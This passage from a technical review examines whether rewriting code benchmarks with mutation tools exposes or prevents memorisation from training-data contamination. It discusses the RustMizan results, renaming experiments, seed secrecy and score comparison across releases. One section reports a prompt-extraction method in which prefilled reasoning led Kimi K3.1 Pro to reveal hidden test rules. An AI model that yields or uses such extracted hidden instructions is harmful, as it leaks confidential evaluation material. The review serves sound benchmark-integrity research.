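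A model could have found the line without recalling it, because another branch of the same function calls `next(pos)` just before returning. But the variant contains that branch too, with `pos` renamed to `position`, and Claude did not find the line there. Recall therefore seems the best explanation for the result on this bug. Since de Koning picked the bug because the fall was so large, it is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

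### When rewriting raised scores

Doubts about this kind of evidence go back at least to March 2024, when *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (Cao, Zhang and Cheung, 2024) reported tests of eight models on Python functions from GitHub. The models had to supply the missing last statement of each function. The researchers then applied five operators, one at a time, to 384 functions from 2021, which most of the models could have trained on.

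Converting loops raised the scores of all eight models by 1.7 to 11.4 points. Flipping `if` conditions helped some models and hurt others. Cao and colleagues concluded that structural rewriting may do nothing against contamination.

The gains from loop conversion may come from comparing scores on different sets of functions. All eight scores after conversion match whole numbers of answers out of 122, which suggests that they cover only the functions with loops, while the original scores cover all 384. Functions with loops may well have more predictable last lines, such as `return result`. The tables of Guan and colleagues have the same mismatch, except that here it seems to have produced gains.

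Another operator avoids the mismatch because it works on every function. It adds two lines above the function to measure its running time and memory use, and leaves the function unchanged. All eight models scored 1.9 to 15.9 points lower, although every line they might have memorised was still there. The added lines could still interfere with recall, but it is at least as likely that they distracted the models.

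Renaming had mixed and mostly small effects, but even a careful synonym can do harm. In one example, a line in the original read a video file, converted it to base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) and stored the result in a variable called `encoded`. The tool renamed the variable `ciphered`. The words are close in everyday English, but to a programmer "ciphered" means encrypted, and the function didn't encrypt anything. The new name would also mislead a model that had never seen the function.

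Cao and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with measures of familiarity. They calculated StarCoder's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, on groups of functions. StarCoder's training data ends in March 2022, yet the group from 2023 had the lowest perplexity, meaning it was the most familiar. The researchers suspect that programmers had begun to use AI assistants, whose code tends to get high probability from language models.

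### Consistent renaming and scrambling

An evaluator can also test whether a model uses the code it is given at all. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) does this for decompilation, which turns a compiled program back into readable source code. Compiling discards the programmer's names, so a decompiler generates labels such as `param_1` and `iVar1`. Language models can replace these with sensible names, either by working out what each variable does or by recognising a familiar kind of function.

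To tell these apart, one can disturb the labels and see whether the model's names get worse. How one disturbs them matters a great deal. Here is a small loop, followed by two altered versions:

```
a = 0
for b in c:
    a = a + b
```

```
c = 0
for a in b:
    c = c + a
```

```
b = 0
for a in a:
    c = b + c
```

The first altered version gives each variable a new name and uses that name throughout, so the program still adds up a list. The last version gives each occurrence of a variable a random name, which breaks the program because the total, the list and the current item can no longer be told apart.

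Asjad measured the difference by checking whether each pair of references to the same variable still shared a name. The loop has four such pairs, three for `a` and one for `b`. Consistent renaming keeps all four, and the scrambled version keeps one. In the first test on real decompiled code, renaming kept 100% of the pairs and scrambling kept 28%, which is about what chance would give.

The check exposed a serious mistake. The first version of the experiment was supposed to destroy the links between variables, but it only renamed the variables consistently, which left the links intact. A complete draft had already reported a result from that version before outside readers noticed. Evaluators who use mutation could likewise measure what each operator removes before they interpret a lower score.

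With the mistake corrected, Asjad tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 25 textbook functions and on 20 new ones, which were written after the analysis plan was fixed and were kept private. The model's names were better than chance on both sets. Scrambling the labels made no detectable difference on either set, and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same result. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, even one of more than a quarter of the score's useful range.

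The models did equally well when the links between variables were gone, but memorisation cannot explain this because the functions were new. The models may have inferred names from what scrambling leaves in place, such as the arithmetic and the shape of the loops, or defaulted to names like `count` and `index` that suit most short functions. So neither an unchanged score nor a lower one after an edit proves recall.

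Scrambling could give stronger evidence of memorisation on benchmarks with definite answers, because a scrambled function no longer determines the published output. If a model still gave that output far more often than a model that had not seen the benchmark, it would have to be getting the output from memory.

The study also shows that a fault in the testing program can make rewritten code look worse than it is. At first the models' improved code seemed to work about 20 percentage points less often than the raw decompiler output, because Asjad's testing program could not connect functions that the models had renamed as instructed. After the program was repaired, 75 of 125 improved versions passed their tests, against 77 of the raw ones. Mutation has the same weakness wherever a tool has to translate new names back before running the tests, because any error in that step lowers only the variants'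 scores.

### Four scores instead of two

Evaluators can resolve most of these ambiguities by testing two copies of a model, only one of which was trained on the benchmark, on both the original and rewritten code. De Koning proposes this experiment as future work. An ideal mutation operator would lower the contaminated copy's score and leave the clean copy's unchanged.

Suppose the results are as follows, in per cent:

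| | Originals | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | 50 | 42 |
| Contaminated copy | 80 | 55 |

An evaluator with only the contaminated copy would see a fall of 25 points and might call all of it memorisation. The clean copy fell by eight points, which cannot be lost recall, so about 17 points remain:

(80 − 55) − (50 − 42) = 17.

Contamination had raised the score on the originals by 30 points. The contaminated copy is still 13 points ahead on the variants, so rewriting removed a little over half of that advantage. An evaluator can therefore tell how much harder the variants are and how much of the advantage from contamination remains, neither of which can be worked out from the 25-point fall alone.

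The subtraction assumes that the added difficulty lowers both copies' scores by the same number of points, which is only roughly true. Rewriting lowered the clean copy's odds of success from 1 to 0.72. If it lowered the contaminated copy's odds of 4 by the same factor, that copy's score would drop from 80% to 74%, so difficulty would account for six points and lost recall for the other 19. The choice between points and odds can change the conclusion when scores are near 0% or 100%.

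Both copies of the model should also have had the same amount of training, since fine-tuning on anything changes a model. Evaluators could extend the split-half design by training each copy on a different half of the benchmark, so that each serves as the clean model for the items it has not seen. They could use several variants per program and several training runs to estimate how much of the result is due to chance.

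The fine-tuning test by Guan and colleagues already includes all four scores, but for one small model and without matched training for the clean copy. Sun and colleagues use three of the four to measure fidelity and resistance. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) examines the first stage of training, comparing a control group with code models pre-trained on data that contained parts of the test items. For large language models, it instead compares items from the training data with versions altered by hand to make recall harder. This comparison has the original difficulty, because the altered items may be harder for other reasons.

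Outsiders face the same obstacle with commercial models, which they cannot retrain. They can use newer tasks instead of a clean copy of the model, as in the SWE-rebench control for coding agents, but then the tasks differ as well as the exposure. Estimating the added difficulty from an open model would not work well either, because one model's loss is a poor guide to another's. On the same Defects4J variants, Llama lost 46% of its score and GPT-4o lost 6%. A developer could run the full test before releasing a model by leaving half of a benchmark out of one copy's training data.

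## Whether repeated refreshing keeps working after each release

Once the variants from a refresh reach the training data of later models, the refreshed benchmark is contaminated, as the original was. Supporters of mutation reply that evaluators can always generate new variants. Whether this keeps working depends on what models learn from the originals and earlier variants, and on whether scores from different rounds remain comparable.

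### The refresh cycle

The evaluators keep the original programs and their labels in an archive. For each new evaluation, they go through the same steps:

1. Draw a new seed.
2. Generate a variant of every program from its original.
3. Check that each variant compiles, passes its tests and has correct labels, and undo any rewrite that fails.
4. Test the models, preferably on variants from several seeds.
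5. Publish the scores, with or without the variants.

The next round of rewriting starts from the original programs again, because rewriting the latest variants would add more clutter to them. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair*, applied up to nine kinds of rewrite to the same faulty programs. As they combined more kinds, the models repaired fewer variants and human developers found the code less readable.

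*RustMizan* is designed for this cycle, on the expectation that later models will train on whatever is public, including variants. It therefore hosts only the originals, and researchers are asked to generate mutated sets with a single command and test on those.

However, they published complete logs of their own agents' runs, and 12 of the 16 logs cover mutated programs. Agents read code by printing it, so the logs probably put much of the mutated code online anyway. A later evaluation would need a new seed.

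### Evidence from RustMizan

The benchmark has 173 programs based on 42 flaws. Each flaw appears in programs of up to three sizes (a whole package, a single file and a single function). Where a fix exists, the benchmark also includes repaired versions. An agent can read and compile the code before it reports whether the program is vulnerable, the type of flaw, and which functions and lines contain the flaw.

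The creators tested four models on the originals and on three mutated sets. For the "benign" set, the tool changes the layout, converts loops, swaps the branches of `if` statements, adds neutral comments and helper functions, and renames functions and variables. The "Rust-specific" set has 14 other edits, such as writing `64` as `64 * 1` or adding a pointless `let x = x;`. For the "malignant" set, the tool adds names such as `safe_fn_1` and comments that falsely call the code safe. Before making any of these changes, it deletes all existing comments, because some mention the fix.

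The table gives the F1 score for finding vulnerable lines, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Programs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 23.2 | 23.1 | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| Benign set | 19.7 | 20.7 | 16.4 | 25.2 |
| Rust-specific set | 24.0 | 22.2 | 15.5 | 19.6 |
| Malignant set | 12.8 | 19.7 | 14.3 | 14.7 |

Scores fell by an average of 0.5 points on the benign set and 0.7 on the Rust-specific set. Earlier studies had found losses of 24% to 49% after similar rewriting, so the creators conclude that there is no evidence of contamination in the overall scores.

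The average change for the benign set is small partly because Qwen gained 5.0 points while the other three models lost 1.1 to 3.5. Each model made only one attempt per program, so all of these differences could be chance. But the low scores on the originals do rule out widespread memorisation of the line labels, which would have produced much higher scores. This is expected of a new benchmark, and it reveals little about mutation because there was hardly any contamination to remove. The malignant set shows again that scores can fall for other reasons, since misleading comments and names lowered scores by an average of 5.6 points.

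The creators also searched a small sample of the logs for signs of recall and found one case. While examining code from the smallvec library, Gemini 3.1 Pro cited CVE-2018-20991, a number from the public CVE catalogue of security flaws, along with the affected version and a suspected location. None of this information was in its prompt. The number does not belong to any of the benchmark's 42 flaws, so Gemini had apparently recalled a different flaw in the same library, which could have misled it as easily as helped it.

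The creators fine-tuned three small open models on the originals for ten passes to see how mutation affects a model that is certainly contaminated. This raised line F1 on the originals by 47 to 72 points. The fine-tuned models' line F1 was 44 to 77 points lower on the benign and malignant sets than on the originals, and the creators take this as confirmation that mutation works.

Other scores from the same experiment are less encouraging. The next table gives F1 for naming the vulnerable functions, before and after fine-tuning.

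| Model | Originals | Benign | Rust-specific | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 → 50.0 | 6.0 → 18.2 | 1.3 → 43.1 | 6.7 → 20.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.7 → 71.6 | 13.2 → 67.4 | 15.5 → 74.2 | 8.4 → 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.5 → 82.1 | 2.5 → 61.4 | 4.5 → 82.0 | 0.9 → 50.0 |

On the benign set, Qwen3 kept about 90% of its gain, Qwen2.5-Coder 75% and Llama 25%. The models split the same way on the simplest question, whether a program is vulnerable at all. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on the originals from 52.7% to 100%, and the fine-tuned model also scored 100% on the Rust-specific and malignant sets. Qwen3 scored at least 95% on both sets, while Llama lost nearly all of its advantage on them.

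The results for lines and functions probably differ because of the labels. Deleting comments and inserting helper functions moves the flaw to a different line, so a memorised line number becomes wrong. The program is still vulnerable or safe as before, and a model that recognises the faulty function can copy its new name from the code. On the benign set, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder named at least one correct function in 71.4% of the vulnerable programs but at least one correct line in only 14.3%. It seems to have recognised the place but given an outdated line number.

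Much of *RustMizan*'s success against contamination may therefore come from changing the answer, which mutation does not normally do. The Rust-specific edits removed little of the gain, and *RustMizan* recommends them for testing robustness instead.

### Training on earlier variants

Repeated refreshing may become less effective if a developer trains a model on the variants from every past release, or on thousands more made with the public tool. This is plausible because a model that sees many versions of a program is more likely to learn what they share, but the claim still rests mostly on argument. The direct test would be to train a model on ten rounds of variants and evaluate it on an eleventh. The experiments with *RustMizan* trained models only on originals. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* trained models on items rewritten by a language model, but tested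 them on originals.

Related experiments show that models can learn to cope with altered text. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, made 198 fine-tuned versions of six models, most of them trained on programming tasks with typing errors, synonyms or reworded sentences. This training usually reduced the drop in scores on altered prompts by around 4% to 6%, but slightly lowered scores on normal ones. The experiments altered only task descriptions, so the result is only an analogy for rewritten code.

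The method in Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SemRep*, is closer to training with a mutation tool. They used reinforcement learning to teach models to write equivalent versions of programs. Write I(compiles) for 1 if the new program compiles and 0 if not, and I(same output) for 1 if it matches the original on a set of tests. The reward is

α × I(compiles) + β × I(same output),

where α and β are fixed weights. After this stage and further training on code editing, the models were 6.7% more robust to behaviour-preserving rewrites than models that had spent the same training budget on editing alone. None of this required benchmark programs.

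Such training could narrow the score gap between originals and variants without removing any contamination. Suppose a model has memorised 100 published repairs and has also learned to recognise code whose names and loops have been changed. It would then score well on both versions, and an evaluator might conclude from the small gap that the model was uncontaminated.

A model could also learn the patterns that a public tool leaves in its output. *RustMizan*'s tool removes all existing comments, then adds neutral ones from a fixed pool around each vulnerable line. It renames only functions and variables within ten lines of the flaw, giving them names like `fn_1_abc123`. Comments and odd names are therefore likely to cluster around the flaw in a finished benign variant. The four models in the main test apparently did not use this clue, since their line scores stayed near 20, but a model trained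 on the tool's output might. Making the same kinds of edit throughout every program, including programs without a flaw, would remedy this.

### Undoing the rewrites

A model might instead reverse the rewriting before it answers. Xue and colleagues built a program repair system that does this. They rewrote bugs from Defects4J to produce 30,471 pairs of altered and original code, and trained two small models to recover the original from the altered version. They then ran other altered bugs through these models before passing the output to Llama 3 for repair.

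The larger of the two cleaning models restored more than 20% of the programs exactly and moved about 75% of them closer to the original text. Among the bugs it could repair in their original form, Llama 3 8B repaired 44.0% of the altered versions before cleaning and 65.7% after. Llama 3 70B improved from 53.6% to 61.7%.

Xue and colleagues attribute the improvement to more readable code. Restoring the published text could also have helped Llama recall published fixes, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Either way, the result shows that preprocessing can undo part of a refresh.

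The conditions favoured the cleaning models, which had been trained on the same nine rewrites they later had to undo. The renaming was also easy to reverse because it only added an ending to each name, so `count` might become `count_var1`. Replacing `count` with `var1` or `QxL` would remove the original name. Asking the language models to tidy up the code lowered the share of variants they repaired by 20.5%. De Koning and colleagues consider it unclear how well the approach would generalise.

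Research on obfuscation, the practice of disguising code to make it hard to understand, suggests that training strongly affects how well models handle mutated programs. In *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025), fine-tuning greatly increased how often models turned disguised programs back into code that compiled and worked. Disguised arithmetic was among the easier cases. The hardest were opaque predicates, which are conditions that always have the same value but don't appear to. The always-true conditions that a mutation tool adds, such as `8 > 6`, are much simpler, and a model or an ordinary compiler can easily remove them.

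Developers may train models to undo rewrites for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Queyrut and colleagues note that ObscuraCoder trained models to disguise and restore code to improve their general programming ability. For a benchmark that developers will see many times, operators that discard information, such as random renaming, therefore seem safer than those that only add clutter.

### Answers that stay correct

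New seeds do not help if a model has memorized something that stays true in every variant. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not specify each voice's range. The researchers wrote the beginning of Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning for this task so that the model would continue by listing its instructions. The list included the exact ranges for all four voices, which appear only in the hidden tests.

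With this technique, the model stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, while the older Kimi K3 did so on six. A mutation tool could rename everything in the task's files, but the tests would still check the same four ranges. The researchers also cite an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task file so that it contradicted a hidden rule. Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule. Such an edit exposes recall because the remembered rule no longer matches the task file, whereas a model that followed the remembered rule after a behaviour-preserving edit would still get credit.

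The same researchers measured how models' scores change when a task's requirements or starting code are altered. They used DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 tasks that its creators wrote from scratch and never submitted to the projects concerned, to limit contamination. A second benchmark, MaxxBench, modifies 89 of these tasks and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the 89 original tasks and 62.5% of the modified versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

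The researchers read these drops as a sign that the models had overfitted to the familiar tasks. If so, even newly written tasks quickly lose their value as tests. But the modified tasks may simply be harder, and the comparison includes no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals.

Detectors based on paraphrases miss what a model can still recall after a benchmark item is rewritten. Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that such detectors, including their own, measure only contamination that depends on the wording. The results for yes/no questions in *RustMizan* show that the contamination these detectors miss can be large for code as well.

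### Keeping variants, seeds or originals secret

Evaluators have to decide how much of each release to publish.

| Policy | What others can check | What models can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the variants | Every item and every score | The originals and all past variants |
| Publish the originals, keep the seed secret | The originals, the tool and its rules | The originals and any variants made with the public tool |
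| Keep the originals private | Only the scores and a description of the method | Whatever evaluations reveal |

A secret seed prevents developers from training on the exact variants before the test only if the seed is hard to guess. Anyone with the originals and the tool can generate the variants for seeds 1 to 1,000, so evaluators should use a long random number. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the seed before the test and the seed itself afterwards. The hash does not reveal the seed, but it lets others confirm that the evaluators didn't try several and pick the one that suited them.

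Once the benchmark's maintainers reveal the seed, the variants generated from it become public and should not serve as a hidden test again. The original programs were already public, so keeping the seed secret does not protect against a model that has learned a program's logic or its answer.

Keeping the original programs private gives stronger protection, but this is rarely possible for benchmarks built from real software. The flaws in *RustMizan*, for example, come from a public database, and their repairs are in public repositories. A benchmark of newly written programs can stay private, but then outsiders cannot check it for wrong labels or weak tests.

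*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives a reason to withhold some variants. During fine-tuning, contamination and real improvement both raise the benchmark score, so developers can't tell them apart from the score alone. They need a measurement from outside the training process, such as variants that the evaluators have withheld or a test set built after the training data was collected.

Testing a commercial model also gives the test material to its provider, which may later train on it. In *RustMizan*'s main test, the four models used about 243 million tokens on the originals alone. In a separate experiment, *RustMizan* sent each program's complete code to the providers in a single request. It withheld the labels, but a model's correct answers also pass through the provider's systems.

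Comparing scores on originals and variants makes this worse, because evaluators must then send both versions. They can limit the damage by sending each provider variants generated from a different seed, which would also help trace a leak. If a later model scored higher on the variants sent to one provider than on equally difficult variants from other seeds, evaluators would have reason to check that provider first.

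### Comparing scores between releases

New variants make it harder to tell whether a change in score means anything. Suppose a model's results differ on 75 items (15%) between two releases of a 500-item benchmark, each changing either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the releases are equally difficult, each change is equally likely to go either way.

The net change is then the sum of 75 steps of +1 or −1. Its standard deviation is √75, or about 8.7 items, and 95% of the time it will be within 1.96 × 8.7 ≈ 17 items of zero. As a share of the whole benchmark, that is

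1.96 × √(0.15 / 500) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. Even 45 gains and 30 losses, a net rise of three points, would be within the range of chance. Two leading models often differ by less than this.

Using several seeds per release reduces the noise. If the changes come only from luck and the choice of variant, averaging over *k* independent seeds divides the margin by √*k*, so four seeds would lower it from 3.4 points to 1.7. Several seeds also help find faulty variants. If every model solves an item under three seeds and fails it under the fourth, the fault is more likely to be in the fourth rewrite than in the models.

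A release may be harder overall, perhaps because the evaluators have added new operators. More seeds cannot correct for this, so the evaluators need anchors, which are items that stay the same in every release. Suppose one model is tested on the first release and a different model on the second. Both solve 60% of the anchors, but the first solves 60% of its variants and the second only 52%. Since the models did equally well on the anchors, the new variants are probably harder.

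Item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare different editions of an exam, makes this more precise. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty *z*. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

A model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 0. If rewriting raises the difficulty to 0.4, the chance drops to about 40%. Evaluators can estimate a new model's ability from the anchors, whose difficulties they already know, and then work out how difficult the new variants are. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* dataset shows that this is feasible for code. The lab fitted the Rasch model to 67,000 results from 134 test subjects on the benchmark's 500 tasks. For results left out of the fit, the predictions ranked a solved case above an unsolved one about 94% of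 the time.

The anchor set has to be fairly large. With 100 anchors and the same 15% rate of changed results, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 7.6 points. Anchors also never change, so models can memorise them, which is the problem refreshing was supposed to solve. A model that has memorised them will appear more able than it is, making the new variants look harder than they are. Evaluators can keep the anchors private or run a few older open models on every release. The weights of those models are fixed, so they cannot have learned from later variants, and a drop in their scores would show that the release had become harder.

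### What new variants cannot renew

Even perfect protection against memorisation would not keep a benchmark useful forever. If models can solve nearly all of its tasks without memorisation, they will solve nearly all of the variants too. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, treats HumanEval+, MBPP+, SWE-bench Verified and version 6 of LiveCodeBench as useful only for comparison with earlier work. A tool could make the programs in these benchmarks harder to read, but the benchmarks would then increasingly measure how well models handle cluttered code.

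Mutation also copies mistakes in the labels. *RustMizan* treats every program as safe once its developers have fixed the known flaw, and acknowledges that this may sometimes be wrong. It describes a test of RAPx, a tool that searches Rust code for memory errors, on the chttp library, which had a flaw that freed the same memory twice. In the repaired version, RAPx no longer reported the error in normal operation, but it warned that the memory could still be freed twice if an earlier call failed at the wrong moment. If the warning is correct, the "safe" label is wrong for that program and every variant of it.

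Rewriting a program also leaves its weak tests in place. De Koning and colleagues point out that a patch can pass a project's tests by deleting the faulty code or returning a fixed value. A test suite that accepts such a patch for the original program will normally accept the equivalent patch for every variant.

Fixing problems like these takes people who understand the tasks. After the first experiments with *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on speeding up scientific programs, its creators compared every task description with the program that checks the answers. They rewrote the descriptions of all 32 tasks and repaired faults in the checking, the timing and the software environment. They had also dropped three candidate tasks they could not score.

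Finally, software changes. Most of the bugs in Defects4J come from code for Java 1.6 to 1.8, released between 2006 and 2014. A mutation tool can produce any number of variants of those bugs, but none will involve the language features, libraries or kinds of mistake that have become common since.
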